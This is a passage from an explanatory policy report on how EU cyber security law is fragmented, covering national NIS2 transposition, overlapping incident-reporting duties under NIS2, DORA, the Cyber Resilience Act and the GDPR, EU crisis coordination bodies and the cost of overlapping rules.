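The rules on fines are an example. For the most important organisations, which NIS2 calls "essential entities", each country must set a maximum fine of at least €10 million or 2% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. One country can set its maximum at that level and another can set it twice as high, and both will have transposed the directive correctly.

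Belgium has used this freedom to demand more proof of compliance. Its essential entities must have their security assessed regularly, for example against the Belgian CyberFundamentals framework or the international standard ISO 27001. The directive lets authorities order audits but doesn't require regular assessments of every essential entity.

Germany's rules may be weaker than NIS2 requires. Section 28 of its law lets companies disregard activities that are negligible compared with their business as a whole when they work out whether they fall into a regulated sector. For example, a factory that sells a little surplus electricity from its solar panels might escape the rules for energy companies. NIS2 contains no such exception, so the Commission could argue that Germany has fallen below the minimum, but it could not bring a case against Belgium for exceeding that minimum.

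Some differences come from options in the directive itself. For example, governments can decide whether it covers local authorities. The Netherlands included them, and its municipalities must register with the national cyber security centre, according to Gemeente.nu's *Cyberbeveiligingswet van kracht* (2026).

### Comparing four national laws

If the hospital company from the start of this section operated in Finland, the Netherlands, France and Ireland, it would face the following situation in early December 2026.

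| Country | Status | Scope | Authorities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finland | Applied since April 2025 | 18 sectors | Several sector regulators |
| Netherlands | Applied since 15 August 2026 | About 8,000 to 10,000 organisations, including municipalities | Registration with the national cyber security centre; sector inspectorates supervise |
| France | Bill passed by the National Assembly in November 2026 | About 15,000 to 18,000 organisations in 18 sectors | ANSSI, the national cyber security agency, with stronger powers |
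| Ireland | Bill approved for publication in December 2026 | Sectors including energy, transport, health and public administration | Twelve sector authorities, led by the national cyber security centre |

All four start from the same list of sectors, so a large hospital will probably fall under the rules everywhere. The differences should matter more for borderline cases, such as a small subsidiary or a municipal service.

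The Dutch law covers about twice as many organisations per inhabitant as the French bill would. The Dutch rules aren't necessarily broader, because both figures are estimates and the Netherlands may have more medium-sized companies in the relevant sectors. To find out, one would have to check the same companies against both laws.

The choice of authority affects how many regulators an organisation deals with. A French hospital will deal with one national agency that specialises in cyber security. In Ireland, a group that owns both a hospital and a power plant may have to deal with two sector authorities. Each will know more about its sector than a cyber security agency would, but the two could interpret the same security requirement differently. The Irish bill gives the national cyber security centre the lead role, which should reduce this risk, though nobody can judge by how much until the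 system is running.

Managers' liability differs too. Under NIS2, managers must approve and oversee their organisation's security measures and follow training. They can also be liable for breaches, but much of the detail is left to national law. Finland's act makes company management personally liable for information security, according to an article on the legal news site Mondaq. In the Netherlands, directors are responsible for the security of both their own organisation and its suppliers, according to Skipr's *Langverwachte Cyberbeveiligingswet nu van kracht* (2026). This probably means that they must check their suppliers, as NIS2 already requires, rather than answer for every supplier's mistakes. Liable managers can therefore face quite different risks, depending on national company law and who can sue.

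Ruohonen's prediction that national versions of the directives would diverge has therefore largely come true. It is less clear how much the divergence matters. The differences in timing are large and easy to document, but the evidence for differences in content comes mostly from legal texts and bills. How far the countries differ in practice will depend on what inspectors demand, and inspectors in France and Ireland don't yet have a law to enforce.

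### Who checks the staff of critical companies?

Background checks are a more difficult case, because countries differed on them long before the CER Directive. Article 14 of the directive requires governments to set out when a critical entity may request checks on people in sensitive roles, people with access to its premises or control systems, and applicants for such jobs.

Ruohonen points out that the EU has not harmonised background checks or security clearances. The agencies that carry out the checks also have no power to do so in another country. This could make checks difficult for critical entities run by multinational companies.

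That is mostly right, but Article 14 sets a minimum. A check must confirm the person's identity and look for criminal offences relevant to the job. Governments must also use the EU's system for exchanging criminal records, and the country that holds the records has ten working days to reply. Suppose the hospital company wants to hire a Polish engineer to run the control systems of a Dutch hospital. The Dutch authorities can obtain the engineer's Polish criminal record, but the directive doesn't require Poland to share information held by its intelligence services.

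Beyond this minimum, each country decides how thorough a check should be. One might look only at criminal records, while another might also examine debts or foreign contacts. An engineer could then pass in one country and fail in another, or need two checks to work at two sites owned by the same company.

This risk is plausible, but no failure has been documented so far. Most of a critical entity's duties begin ten months after its government designates it. Many entities will therefore not have to comply until 2027, even in countries that met the July 2026 deadline for designating them.

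### What must a company in several countries do?

The hospital company cannot follow one country's law everywhere, because Article 26 of NIS2 puts most organisations under the authority of the member state where they are established. If an organisation is established in several, each country supervises it separately. The company has to work out for each country whether the law covers it, where to register, which authority is in charge and what its managers are liable for, and it also has to keep track of two bills that are not yet law.

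The company doesn't need four separate security programmes, though. Forrester advises companies that fall under NIS2, the CER Directive, DORA and the Cyber Resilience Act to build one system for managing risks, incidents and suppliers, then add each law's specific requirements. The same approach should work for four national versions of NIS2. The hospitals can share staff training, backups and a list of suppliers, even if each has to submit its own forms. But a company that applies the strictest national rule everywhere will do more than some countries require.

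Several kinds of digital company have it easier. Cloud providers, data centres, online marketplaces, search engines and social networks, among others, come under the authority of a single country, where they have their *main establishment*. Article 26 sets out how to find it:

1. It is the country where the company mainly takes its decisions on managing cyber security risks.
2. If that is unclear, or if the company takes those decisions outside the EU, it is the country where the company carries out its cyber security operations.
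3. If that is also unclear, it is the country where the company has the most employees.

A provider with no establishment in the EU must appoint a representative in one of the countries where it offers services, and comes under that country's jurisdiction. The main establishment rule doesn't cover telecoms operators, so they answer to the authorities in every country where they provide services.

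These digital companies also face more uniform requirements. In October 2024 the Commission adopted a regulation that spells out the security measures they must take, and it applies directly in every member state. A cloud provider therefore has one supervisor and one detailed set of requirements, while the hospital company may have four of each. In January 2026 the Commission proposed amending NIS2 to reduce national variation in risk management more widely. According to Mondaq, governments would then have a year to change their laws, and they could miss this deadline too.

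Relying on one country's supervision is a disadvantage if that country is late to transpose NIS2. Several large American technology companies have their European headquarters in Ireland. If such a company takes its security decisions in Dublin, Ireland supervises its cloud services across the EU. Until the Irish bill transposing NIS2 becomes law, Irish authorities must largely rely on the 2018 rules implementing the previous directive. The company's customers in Belgium would then depend on a supervisor working largely under those older rules, even though Belgium transposed NIS2 on time.

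## How many reports does one cyber incident require?

A company supervised by only one country's authorities may still have to report the same attack several times, because each EU law has its own reporting duty. In the example below, a ransomware attack on a payment firm requires seven reports under three laws over about five weeks. Reporting is the easiest kind of overlap to measure because the laws specify the deadlines and recipients.

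### What does each law require?

Article 23 of the European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2022/2555* (2022) contains the NIS2 duties. For DORA, the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1772* (2024) sets the thresholds, and its *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/301* (2025) sets the deadlines. Article 14 of the Cyber Resilience Act contains that law's duties, which the law firm Taylor Wessing has set out in a table. The GDPR's duties are in Articles 33 and 34.

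| | NIS2 | DORA | Cyber Resilience Act | GDPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | An incident that compromises data, systems or services | An incident in a financial firm's IT systems | An actively exploited flaw in a product, or a severe incident that affects the product's security | A breach of the security of personal data |
| Threshold | It causes or could cause severe disruption, financial loss or considerable damage to others | It affects critical services, and either involves malicious access that may lead to data loss or meets two other thresholds | Flaw: reliable evidence of exploitation. Incident: it threatens important data or functions, or could spread malicious code | Any breach, unless a risk to people's rights is unlikely |
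| Clock starts | When the organisation becomes aware of the significant incident | When the firm classifies the incident as major | When the manufacturer becomes aware of the exploited flaw or severe incident | When the organisation becomes aware of the breach |
| First report | 24 hours | 4 hours, and normally no later than 24 hours after the firm becomes aware of the incident | 24 hours | 72 hours |
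| Second report | 72 hours | 72 hours after the first report | 72 hours | None, though details may follow in stages |
| Final report | 1 month after the second report | 1 month after the latest intermediate report | Flaw: 14 days after a fix or workaround is available. Incident: 1 month after the second report | None |
| Recipient | CSIRT or another national authority | Financial supervisor | A national CSIRT and ENISA, through one platform | Data protection authority |
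| Main content | Suspected malice, cross-border impact, severity, root cause, remedies | Services and countries affected, attack techniques, root cause, costs | The product, the flaw, the fix, what users can do | Number and type of people and records affected, likely consequences, remedies |

DORA has the most precise thresholds. An incident meets one if it affects more than 10% of a service's clients, or more than 100,000 of them. It meets others if it takes a critical service down for more than two hours, costs more than €100,000, affects two or more member states, or is reported in the media. A three-hour failure of a bank's payments that a newspaper reports may therefore be a major incident, even if no attack caused it.

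DORA's 24-hour limit for the first report has an exception. If a firm takes longer than 24 hours to classify an incident as major, the report is due four hours after classification. This gives firms time to investigate, but it also lets them postpone the deadline by classifying slowly.

The Cyber Resilience Act's reporting duty, the newest of the four, took effect in September 2026. ENISA's reporting platform opened the same day, according to *Eighteen Days to CRA Reporting* (2026), an unofficial guide from cyberresilienceact.eu. The duty also covers products already on the market, including those the manufacturer no longer supports, as Addleshaw Goddard's *CRA reporting obligations* explains. Manufacturers don't have to search old products for flaws, but they must report any exploited flaw they learn about.

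### A ransomware attack, hour by hour

Take a payment firm based in one member state with customers in three. It has a banking licence, as some large payment companies do, and it supplies an app that shopkeepers download to accept card payments. Attackers exploit a flaw in the part of the app that runs on the firm's servers, copy customers' records, then encrypt the payment system and demand a ransom.

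The firm's banking licence puts it in a sector that NIS2 covers, whereas ordinary payment firms are outside its scope. The app makes the firm a manufacturer under the Cyber Resilience Act, which would not apply if the flaw had been in software that the firm used only internally.

Hour 0 is the moment when staff find the ransom note. The firm sends each report at the last permitted moment.

| Time | What happens | Law |
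|---|---|---|
| Hour 0 | Staff discover the attack | DORA's 24-hour limit starts |
| Hour 5 | The firm classifies the incident as major | DORA's 4-hour clock starts |
| **Hour 9** | **First report to the financial supervisor** | DORA |
| Hour 10 | Investigators find that the attackers copied customers' records | The GDPR's 72-hour clock starts |
| Hour 24 | Early warning to the CSIRT | NIS2, *removed by DORA* |
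| Hour 30 | Investigators find the flaw in the app | The Cyber Resilience Act's 24-hour and 72-hour clocks start |
| **Hour 54** | **Early warning to the CSIRT and ENISA** | Cyber Resilience Act |
| Hour 70 | Payments resume | |
| Hour 72 | Incident notification to the CSIRT | NIS2, *removed by DORA* |
| **Hour 81** | **Intermediate report to the financial supervisor** | DORA |
| **Hour 82** | **Notification to the data protection authority** | GDPR |
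| **Hour 102** | **Vulnerability notification to the CSIRT and ENISA** | Cyber Resilience Act |
| Day 6 | The firm releases a fix | The Cyber Resilience Act's 14-day clock starts |
| **Day 20** | **Final report to the CSIRT and ENISA** | Cyber Resilience Act |
| About day 33 | Final report to the CSIRT | NIS2, *removed by DORA* |
| **About day 34** | **Final report to the financial supervisor** | DORA |

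The firm sends seven reports to four recipients: its financial supervisor, a CSIRT, ENISA and a data protection authority. It has to track eight time limits, which start at seven different moments.

DORA alone would require three of the seven reports, because a supervisor needs updates as the facts emerge. The overlap with the other two laws therefore adds only four.

The total would be ten without *lex specialis*, which removes the three NIS2 reports. DORA was the only law the Commission listed in its guidelines on NIS2's equivalence clause, according to Societe Generale's *DORA falls out of the scope of NIS 2 cybersecurity Directive*. But the clause removes only the NIS2 reports, so those under the Cyber Resilience Act and the GDPR remain. Hannes Snellman's *Art. 19 DORA*, a law firm's copy of the text, shows that member states may also require financial firms to send their DORA reports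 to the CSIRT. In a country that uses this option, the CSIRT would receive three DORA reports about the attack as well as three about the flaw.

DORA also removed duplicate reporting within finance. Before DORA, reporting thresholds and categories varied considerably between countries, according to the recitals in Springlex's *Reporting of major ICT-related incidents and voluntary notification of significant cyber threats*. The European Central Bank also had its own reporting scheme for the large banks it supervises directly. AFME asked whether these banks had to use both schemes. The European supervisory authorities answered in EBA's *Duplicate ICT Incident Reporting* that the banks need only report under DORA. The national supervisor then forwards the report to the European Central Bank.

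Having customers in three countries adds little to the firm's reporting. Under DORA the firm reports to one supervisor, and EU financial authorities alert other countries if necessary. Under the GDPR it generally notifies the data protection authority in the country of its main establishment, and the Cyber Resilience Act has a similar rule for choosing the CSIRT. But once France and Ireland have passed their NIS2 laws, an attack that disrupted the hospital company from the previous section in four countries could require twelve reports under NIS2 alone.

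The payment firm may have to file up to three more reports under the Cyber Resilience Act if the attack also counts as a severe incident affecting the app's security, though it need not repeat information it has already given. AI laws may require further reports if the incident involves an AI model.

The firm must also tell the people affected, again under three laws. DORA requires it to inform clients whose financial interests are at stake, the GDPR requires it to inform people whom the data breach puts at high risk, and the Cyber Resilience Act requires it to inform affected users of the app. One email might satisfy all three laws for some shopkeepers, but the groups aren't identical. A shopkeeper's customers may never have installed the app, but their card details could have been stolen.

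### Why do three 72-hour deadlines fall at different times?

Three of the firm's deadlines are 72 hours long, but they expire at hours 81, 82 and 102. The DORA deadline runs from the first report, the GDPR deadline from the discovery that personal data is affected, and the Cyber Resilience Act deadline from the discovery that attackers have exploited the flaw. Setting the same number of hours in every law would therefore still leave the firm with several deadlines.

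The starting point for the GDPR deadline is open to dispute. The GDPR's definition of a breach includes the loss of personal data, and data protection authorities treat ransomware that locks such data as a breach of availability. If the payment system contained customers' records, the authority could argue that the clock started at hour 0, when staff found the system encrypted, and not at hour 10, so a cautious firm would file by hour 72.

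The laws also disagree about which events matter. Some incidents at the same firm would trigger only one of the three laws:

- *A faulty software update stops card payments for three hours for a fifth of customers.* The firm must report this under DORA because it affects a critical service and passes the thresholds for clients and downtime. With no attacker and no exposed data, the other two laws probably require nothing.
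- *An employee emails a list of customers' debts to the wrong person.* The GDPR probably requires a report. DORA doesn't, as long as critical services are unaffected.
- *A thief exploits a flaw in the app to break into one shopkeeper's phone.* The Cyber Resilience Act requires a report even if the firm's own systems are working normally.

The act's trigger is unusual because it doesn't depend on how much damage occurs, so one victim is enough. ComplexDiscovery, which covers legal technology, quotes the start of the definition as requiring "reliable evidence" that a malicious actor has exploited the flaw.

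NIS2 leaves more to judgement. An incident is significant if it is "capable of causing" severe disruption, so a hospital may have to report intruders in its network even if staff remove them before anything stops working. The directive required the Commission to specify what counts as significant for cloud providers and other digital companies, but made this optional for other sectors. ENISA notes in its summary of the duties that member states can define specific details, so these may vary. Two hospitals could therefore suffer the same attack and reach different conclusions about whether to report it.

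### Are the differences deliberate?

Many of them are, because the authorities use the reports for different purposes.

A CSIRT helps contain attacks. Under NIS2, it must reply to an early warning within 24 hours where possible, and advise the organisation on limiting the damage if asked. It needs technical traces of the attack, such as the addresses of the attackers' servers, to warn other organisations. A report that arrived after a month of careful investigation would be much less useful.

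A financial supervisor watches for trouble that could spread between firms. If the payment firm's servers fail, shops may be unable to take cards and other banks may be waiting for money. The European Commission designed DORA's thresholds partly to help prevent contagion across the financial sector, so they cover the number of transactions affected and any impact in other countries. The first report is short to avoid burdening staff who are still dealing with the incident.

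A data protection authority protects individuals, so it asks how many people are affected and what could happen to them. Establishing this may take longer than confirming that a server is down, which could explain the 72-hour deadline.

The Cyber Resilience Act deals with flaws that may exist on thousands of other people's devices. The deadline for its final report depends on when a fix becomes available, because the flaw remains dangerous until then. Sending details of an unpatched flaw to every authority would also risk leaks, so the CSIRT that receives the report can delay passing it to other CSIRTs in exceptional circumstances. The European Commission adopted detailed rules for such delays in December 2025. This partly addresses Ruohonen's worry that reports of unpatched flaws could spread too widely.

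These purposes explain the different triggers and much of the difference in content, but they explain the different deadlines less well. When the European Commission set DORA's deadlines, it wrote that they should match those of NIS2 as closely as possible. Yet NIS2 requires the second report within 72 hours of becoming aware of the incident, while DORA requires it within 72 hours of the first report. Under DORA, a bank that sends its first report early must therefore send its second sooner too, which financial stability doesn't obviously require.

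Making firms report the same basic facts several times is also hard to justify. Every authority wants to know what happened, when the firm found out and what it is doing about it. DORA's intermediate report must even include information about the firm's reports to other authorities. A common form could collect the shared facts once and add separate questions for each authority. The Commission has proposed a single-entry point for reports under several laws.

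Authorities already share some of this information. A financial supervisor that receives a DORA report must pass details to other bodies, including the NIS2 authorities or CSIRTs. DORA's recitals also mention data protection authorities. But even if the supervisor has informed the data protection authority, the firm must still notify it.

Under NIS2, if a data protection authority has fined an organisation for conduct that led to a data breach, the cyber security authority may not fine it again for the same conduct, though the organisation may still have to report the incident to both authorities.

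### How does the United States compare?

The United States has a similar problem. The Department of Homeland Security's Cyber Incident Reporting Council, in *Harmonization of Cyber Incident Reporting to the Federal Government* (2023), counted 52 federal reporting requirements in force or proposed, of which 45 were in force under 22 agencies. The total isn't comparable with the payment firm's seven reports, because it covers every sector and no company is subject to all of the requirements. It also leaves out the data breach laws that every state has.

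Some companies do face overlapping requirements, however. According to *CIRCIA Harmonization*, a blog post by the consultancy Ampyx Cyber, a panel convened by the GAO heard that one incident at a utility can require reports to several federal agencies with different deadlines and definitions.

Congress tried to deal with this in the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022, which created the council and ordered the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) to write a reporting rule for critical infrastructure. Companies covered by the rule will have to report serious incidents within 72 hours of reasonably believing that they occurred, and ransom payments within 24 hours. A company does not have to report to CISA if it already gives another federal agency substantially similar information within a similar time and that agency has an agreement to share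 it with CISA. This exception resembles the equivalence test in NIS2.

More than four years after the act passed, the rule is still not in force. Mascellino (2026) reports in *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits* that CISA proposed a version in April 2024 and missed the legal deadline of October 2025 for finishing it. The final version went to the White House for review on 1 October 2026 and was still there on 10 November. Until it takes effect, only civilian federal agencies have to report incidents to CISA. Although the United States has dozens of overlapping requirements, a company that falls outside all of them does not have to tell the federal government about an attack.

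Many commenters on the 2024 proposal asked for closer alignment with other federal rules. National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross said "a lot of attention" had gone into fitting the final rule to existing requirements, according to Federal News Network's *White House cyber leader says CIRCIA will harmonize incident reporting* (2026). But the government had not published the final text when the law firm Wiley reviewed the process in October. Wiley's *Last Call for Public Comment on DHS Cyber Incident Reporting Rules* still listed duplicate reporting among the concerns companies might raise with the White House.

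## Who is in charge of cyber security in the EU?

The payment firm in the previous section has to notify four recipients, but none of them would lead the EU's response if the same attack also hit other countries. Each government is responsible for its own territory. EU bodies mostly collect information, give advice and help when a government asks.

The EU's current plan for serious attacks is the Council of the European Union's *EU blueprint for cyber crisis management* (2025), which replaced a plan from 2017. It is a recommendation, so governments don't have to follow it, but many of the bodies it describes have legal duties under NIS2 or the Cyber Solidarity Act.

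### Who may decide, and who may only advise?

| Body | Members | What it may decide | What it may only advise on or support |
|---|---|---|---|
| National authorities, including CSIRTs | Each government's own staff | How to respond at home; whether to ask for EU help | Other countries' responses |
| CSIRTs network | National CSIRTs, and the EU institutions' own response team, CERT-EU | Whether to activate itself, moving from routine exchanges to crisis work | Whether an incident counts as large-scale; technical remedies |
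| EU-CyCLONe, the European cyber crisis liaison organisation network | National crisis authorities; the Commission joins them in serious incidents | Whether to activate itself | The likely damage and possible countermeasures |
| NIS Cooperation Group | Governments, the Commission and ENISA | Nothing that binds a government or a firm | Policy, including lessons from exercises |
| ENISA | EU agency staff | Whether to pass reports of product flaws to EU-CyCLONe | Almost everything else; it is the secretariat of both networks |
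| Commission | EU officials | Whether to take governments to court; how to implement the cyber reserve | A joint response plan across sectors |
| Council | Ministers from every government | Diplomatic responses; whether to activate the EU's political crisis arrangements, a choice for its presidency | National responses |
| Cyber reserve | Private security companies under contract | Nothing | Technical help for a country that asks |

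None of the EU-level bodies can order a port to disconnect its network, or order a government to make the port do so. The CSIRTs network handles technical evidence, EU-CyCLONe handles crisis management, and the Council handles the politics. Europol, the EU's police agency, can help national investigators if they ask.

In 2024, Ruohonen described a reserve that would have drawn on CSIRT members and staff of EU agencies, and worried that it would compete with the networks for the same people. The reserve now consists of services from private companies, so that worry matters less. A government may still hesitate to let a foreign company into the control systems of its railways during an attack.

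### A coordinated attack on ports and railways

In June 2026, more than 5,000 people took part in a two-day exercise based on the blueprint, which ENISA's *Cyber Europe 2026* (2026) describes. In the scenario, attackers disrupted port logistics and navigation, froze cross-border trains and used ransomware against ticketing services. Suppose this really happened in the Netherlands, Germany and Poland. Under the blueprint, the response would go roughly as follows:

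1. The three national CSIRTs help the ports and railways contain the attack. ENISA receives information about significant cross-border incidents under NIS2, and the blueprint encourages governments to share more through the two networks.
2. The CSIRTs compare technical evidence and may find that the same attackers are responsible. Their network advises EU-CyCLONe on whether the incident is large-scale, which means that it exceeds one country's capacity or significantly affects at least two countries.
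3. EU-CyCLONe assesses the damage, proposes countermeasures and briefs the Council. The Commission connects it with the EU's crisis mechanisms for transport and other sectors.
4. Any of the three governments can ask for the reserve, which should arrive within 24 hours.
5. If the crisis is serious enough, the Council's presidency activates the political crisis arrangements, and the Council coordinates the political response.

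Leadership is least clear in steps 2 and 3. Each network decides on its own whether to activate, so one could be in crisis mode while the other is not. They also have no common scale for comparing the severity of incidents in different countries. The Council of the European Union gave EU-CyCLONe until June 2027 to agree on one.

Responsibility for coordination is split too. The Commission, working through EU-CyCLONe, should ensure "coherence and coordination" between cyber measures and the EU's other crisis measures. The Council should ensure almost the same thing at the political level. If they disagreed during a crisis below the threshold for full political activation, it isn't obvious whose view would prevail.

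Disagreements between governments are harder to resolve. Germany might shut down part of its rail network to stop the attack from spreading, which could strand freight from Dutch ports. EU-CyCLONe could propose a compromise and ministers could negotiate one, but Germany would still decide what happens to its own railways.

Ruohonen wrote in 2024 that it was unclear who would lead in a union-wide crisis, and suggested that the Commission might have to step in. The blueprint gives political coordination to the Council in the most serious cases. The Council's role was probably already clearer in 2024 than Ruohonen suggested, since its crisis arrangements already existed and the 2017 plan explained how cyber bodies fitted into them. The blueprint is clearer than the 2017 plan about the steps below the political level, but it doesn't put anyone in command of them.

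Some of the practical work was also unfinished when the Council adopted the plan. Diagrams of who sends what to whom were due in June 2026. The Commission has until the end of 2026 to propose a common set of secure communication tools, and the EU bodies and networks then have another year to agree on it. Until then, crisis managers may not all have compatible secure channels.

The June exercise was the first in the Cyber Europe series to test the reserve. ENISA planned to write after-action reports on the weaknesses it found, and the European Commission wants to use the lessons to consolidate the blueprint. Such an exercise can show whether people know the procedures, but it is a weaker test of whether governments would share embarrassing or secret information during a real attack.

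*Cyber Activity Balance 2025* (2026), from EuRepoC, a research project that tracks politically relevant cyber operations, points out that the Commission's approach assumes better operational mechanisms can close most coordination gaps. That assumption fails if governments withhold information because they don't trust the recipients.

### The dispute over unpatched flaws

A dispute over the Cyber Resilience Act centred on trust. The Commission originally proposed that manufacturers report actively exploited flaws to ENISA, which would then inform the national CSIRTs.

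Some governments objected, partly on national security grounds. Ruohonen thinks they may have trusted ENISA and worried more about the other bodies that could receive the information. Ruohonen names Europol's cyber crime centre and INTCEN, the EU's intelligence centre, as bodies that might even want to exploit the flaws, but gives no evidence that either planned to.

A central record of unpatched flaws would attract attackers. But a CSIRT that has not been told about a flaw cannot warn the hospitals that use the affected product.

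Under the compromise, ENISA and one national CSIRT receive the manufacturer's report at the same time. The CSIRT must then forward it without delay to the CSIRTs of the other countries where the product is on sale. ENISA runs the reporting platform, but the national CSIRT controls how the report reaches other countries.

The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2026/881* (2026) sets out three kinds of reason for which the receiving CSIRT may delay forwarding a report:

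- *The information is too dangerous to share.* The risks must outweigh the benefits, and limits on how recipients handle the report must be insufficient. One of four further conditions must also hold: the manufacturer expects to have a patch or other remedy within 72 hours; the report contains enough detail to build an attack; the CSIRT can share enough for others to protect themselves without the full report; or researchers and the manufacturer are already coordinating when to disclose the flaw.
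- *The recipient isn't secure.* The CSIRT may hold a report back from another country's team that has suffered an attack, or that it has good reason to think cannot keep the report confidential.
- *The platform isn't secure.* If someone has broken into ENISA's platform, the CSIRT can wait until ENISA has restored it.

In all three cases ENISA still sees the full report, except in what the act calls "particularly exceptional circumstances". Article 16, on EUR-Lex, requires the manufacturer to indicate that attackers have used the flaw in only one country, that sharing the details would probably harm that country's essential interests, or that sharing them would create an imminent high risk. ENISA then learns only that a report exists, what the product is, roughly how the attack works and that someone has raised security grounds. If ENISA suspects a systemic risk, it must recommend that the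 CSIRT share the full report, but it cannot compel the CSIRT to share it.

ENISA's guidance limits this last exception to the 72-hour notification of an exploited flaw. The 24-hour early warning always reaches ENISA, although the manufacturer can leave out technical details.

In the payment app example, the firm reported the flaw at hour 102 and released a fix on day 6, less than two days later. If it told its CSIRT to expect the fix within 72 hours, the CSIRT might be allowed to delay sharing the report with other countries until the danger had passed. That would do little harm, because the flaw was on the firm's own servers and only the firm could patch it. The same delay for a router flaw could leave thousands of organisations exposed when they might have protected themselves by disconnecting the device or changing a setting.

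The compromise largely meets the governments' objection. ENISA must also write security rules that limit details of unpatched flaws to people who need to know them, which partly answers Ruohonen's complaint that the new policies put no clear firewalls between EU agencies. But the compromise also lets one national team keep the rest of the EU waiting. If that team doubts another country's security, the other country's team has to provide evidence that it has fixed the shortcomings, and the regulation doesn't say who settles a dispute between them.

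The exception for "essential interests" is the most open to abuse. A manufacturer is unlikely to know what those interests are unless its government tells it, and a government that wanted to use the flaw for espionage would have a motive to tell it. The reporting duty is too new to show how often anyone will use these exceptions.

### What did the auditors find?

A 2022 audit by the European Court of Auditors, which checks how the EU spends its money, provides better evidence that information sharing fails. It found that EU institutions and agencies did not systematically share important cyber security information with one another, even when they were required to. Incompatible systems made it harder for them to communicate securely, and CERT-EU, which was supposed to help them during attacks, did not operate around the clock at the time.

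These bodies belonged to one administration and had fewer reasons for secrecy than 27 governments have. In its *Opinion 02/2023* (2023), on the proposed Cyber Solidarity Act, the Court reasoned that sharing would be even harder among the more varied bodies in the member states. This inference from the audit is plausible, but the Court did not test it.

The act funds security operations centres, which monitor networks for signs of an attack. The auditors supported its aims but expected the centres to overlap with the CSIRTs, since both detect and respond to threats and gather intelligence about them. They suggested gradually merging some of these structures and setting out clearly who does what.

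They also doubted that the new centres would receive enough data. No EU rule required companies or CSIRTs to report to the centres. To encourage sharing, the proposal would fund a national centre only if it committed to joining a cross-border one, but a centre that took the money and did not join within two years would not have to repay it.

The Commission had not assessed the proposal's likely effects in advance because, it said, the proposal was urgent. It pointed to a 2018 assessment of the funding programme behind the act, but the auditors noted that this did not cover the new measures. The Commission also gave no estimate of the measures' total cost. These omissions are better evidence of hasty lawmaking than the proposal's date alone, though an assessment might still have supported the same design.

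Some of the auditors' advice seems to have had an effect. They criticised the lack of a deadline for answering requests for the reserve, and the blueprint now has the 24-hour target. Less has changed about the overlap. The blueprint still lists the cross-border centres, now called cyber hubs, separately from the CSIRTs network. The hubs must tell both networks and the Commission about large-scale incidents, which may improve coordination but doesn't reduce the number of bodies.

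### Why are agencies harder to change than rules?

Political scientists use the term *path dependence* for the way earlier decisions make some later choices easier and others harder. Closing an agency is harder than changing a reporting deadline because it means moving staff, ending contracts, transferring databases and rewriting every law that gives the agency a task. The people who work with it also lose contacts and routines that took years to build. Adding a task to an existing agency, or setting up a new network beside it, is usually easier.

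The EU's cyber institutions fit this pattern. The EU set up ENISA in 2005 and made its mandate permanent in 2019, according to the European Commission. The 2016 NIS Directive created the CSIRTs network, according to Centre for Cybersecurity Belgium's *The Council of the European Union has adopted a new Cybersecurity Blueprint* (2025). Both outlived the laws that created them. NIS2 then added EU-CyCLONe alongside the CSIRTs network, and the Cyber Solidarity Act added the hubs and the reserve.

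Governments also chose to keep the bodies they had. When the Council asked for a new blueprint in May 2024, it wanted the Commission to use "first and foremost existing structures", according to EU Monitor's *EU Blueprint on cybersecurity crisis management* (2025). The final blueprint also warns against creating sector-specific bodies that would duplicate EU-CyCLONe's work.

But an institution's survival doesn't prove that it is a mistake. The CSIRTs network may have lasted because its members find it useful, and reusing existing bodies is a sensible way to avoid more complexity. To show harmful path dependence, one would need an example of a body that persists even though a better arrangement is available. The hubs and CSIRTs could become such an example if they keep doing the same work and nobody merges them.

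ENISA's responsibilities keep growing. In January 2026 the Commission proposed giving it a stronger role in coordinating the supervision of companies that operate in several countries. The Commission also wants ENISA to run the proposed single-entry point for incident reports.

### Should one agency be in charge?

Critics have long complained that the EU has no central cyber security agency. Ruohonen leaves open whether it should have one, and observes that ENISA is still not a "cyber tsar", even with its larger role.

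The EU's founding treaties are the first obstacle to centralising cyber security. They make national security the sole responsibility of each member state, as the European Court of Auditors points out, and a serious attack on a railway or a power grid usually concerns intelligence services and sometimes the armed forces. Amending NIS2 could not put an EU agency in command of those services or forces. The EU can centralise the supervision of a few companies' products, as it does through the AI Office, more easily than the response to attacks on national infrastructure.

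A central agency would also know less about local conditions. A Dutch CSIRT is more likely to know which systems a particular port uses, whom to call at night and which nearby hospital depends on the same supplier. Similarly, the European Commission says that reports of flaws go to national teams because those teams need an overview of their own territory to put protective measures in place. Some manufacturers also trust their national CSIRT more than they would a distant agency, although Ruohonen notes that this varies by country.

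Most incidents never become European crises. An agency built for rare cross-border attacks, such as one on three countries' railways, would be a poor replacement for the teams that deal with ordinary ransomware every week. It would also be a single point of failure if attackers broke into it.

These arguments are strongest against giving one agency command of the whole response. They are weaker against giving central help to a small country whose CSIRT is overwhelmed, and the reserve already provides some help of this kind. They also don't justify having two networks decide separately whether a crisis has begun. Governments could let one body declare a large-scale incident, which would activate both networks, without giving that body any power over their railways.

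## What has the fragmentation cost?

Nobody knows what the fragmentation of EU cyber security law has cost. The best-known figures measure the cost of regulation as a whole, much of which firms would have to pay even if the EU had one consistent law.

### One audit or three?

Suppose a company falls under three regimes, each requiring 20 security controls, such as encrypted backups or two-step login. Fifteen of the controls are the same in all three, and each regime adds five of its own, so the company needs 30 different controls. Putting a control in place costs €10,000, and an auditor charges €2,000 to check it.

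The company pays for three checks of every shared control if each of the three authorities insists on its own audit, but for only one if they all accept a joint audit.

| | One audit | Three audits |
|---|---|---|
| Putting 30 controls in place | €300,000 | €300,000 |
| Checking them | €60,000 (30 checks) | €120,000 (60 checks) |
| Total | €360,000 | €420,000 |

The separate audits cost this company €60,000. Only that part of its €420,000 total cost came from overlapping rules.

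The answer changes if the 15 controls that aren't shared are really three versions of the same five. For example, each regime might require a different certified encryption product. Complying with one consistent law would then take only 20 controls and cost €240,000, so fragmentation would account for €180,000. Estimating the cost of fragmentation therefore requires first judging whether the differences between the laws serve a purpose.

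### What do the best-known figures measure?

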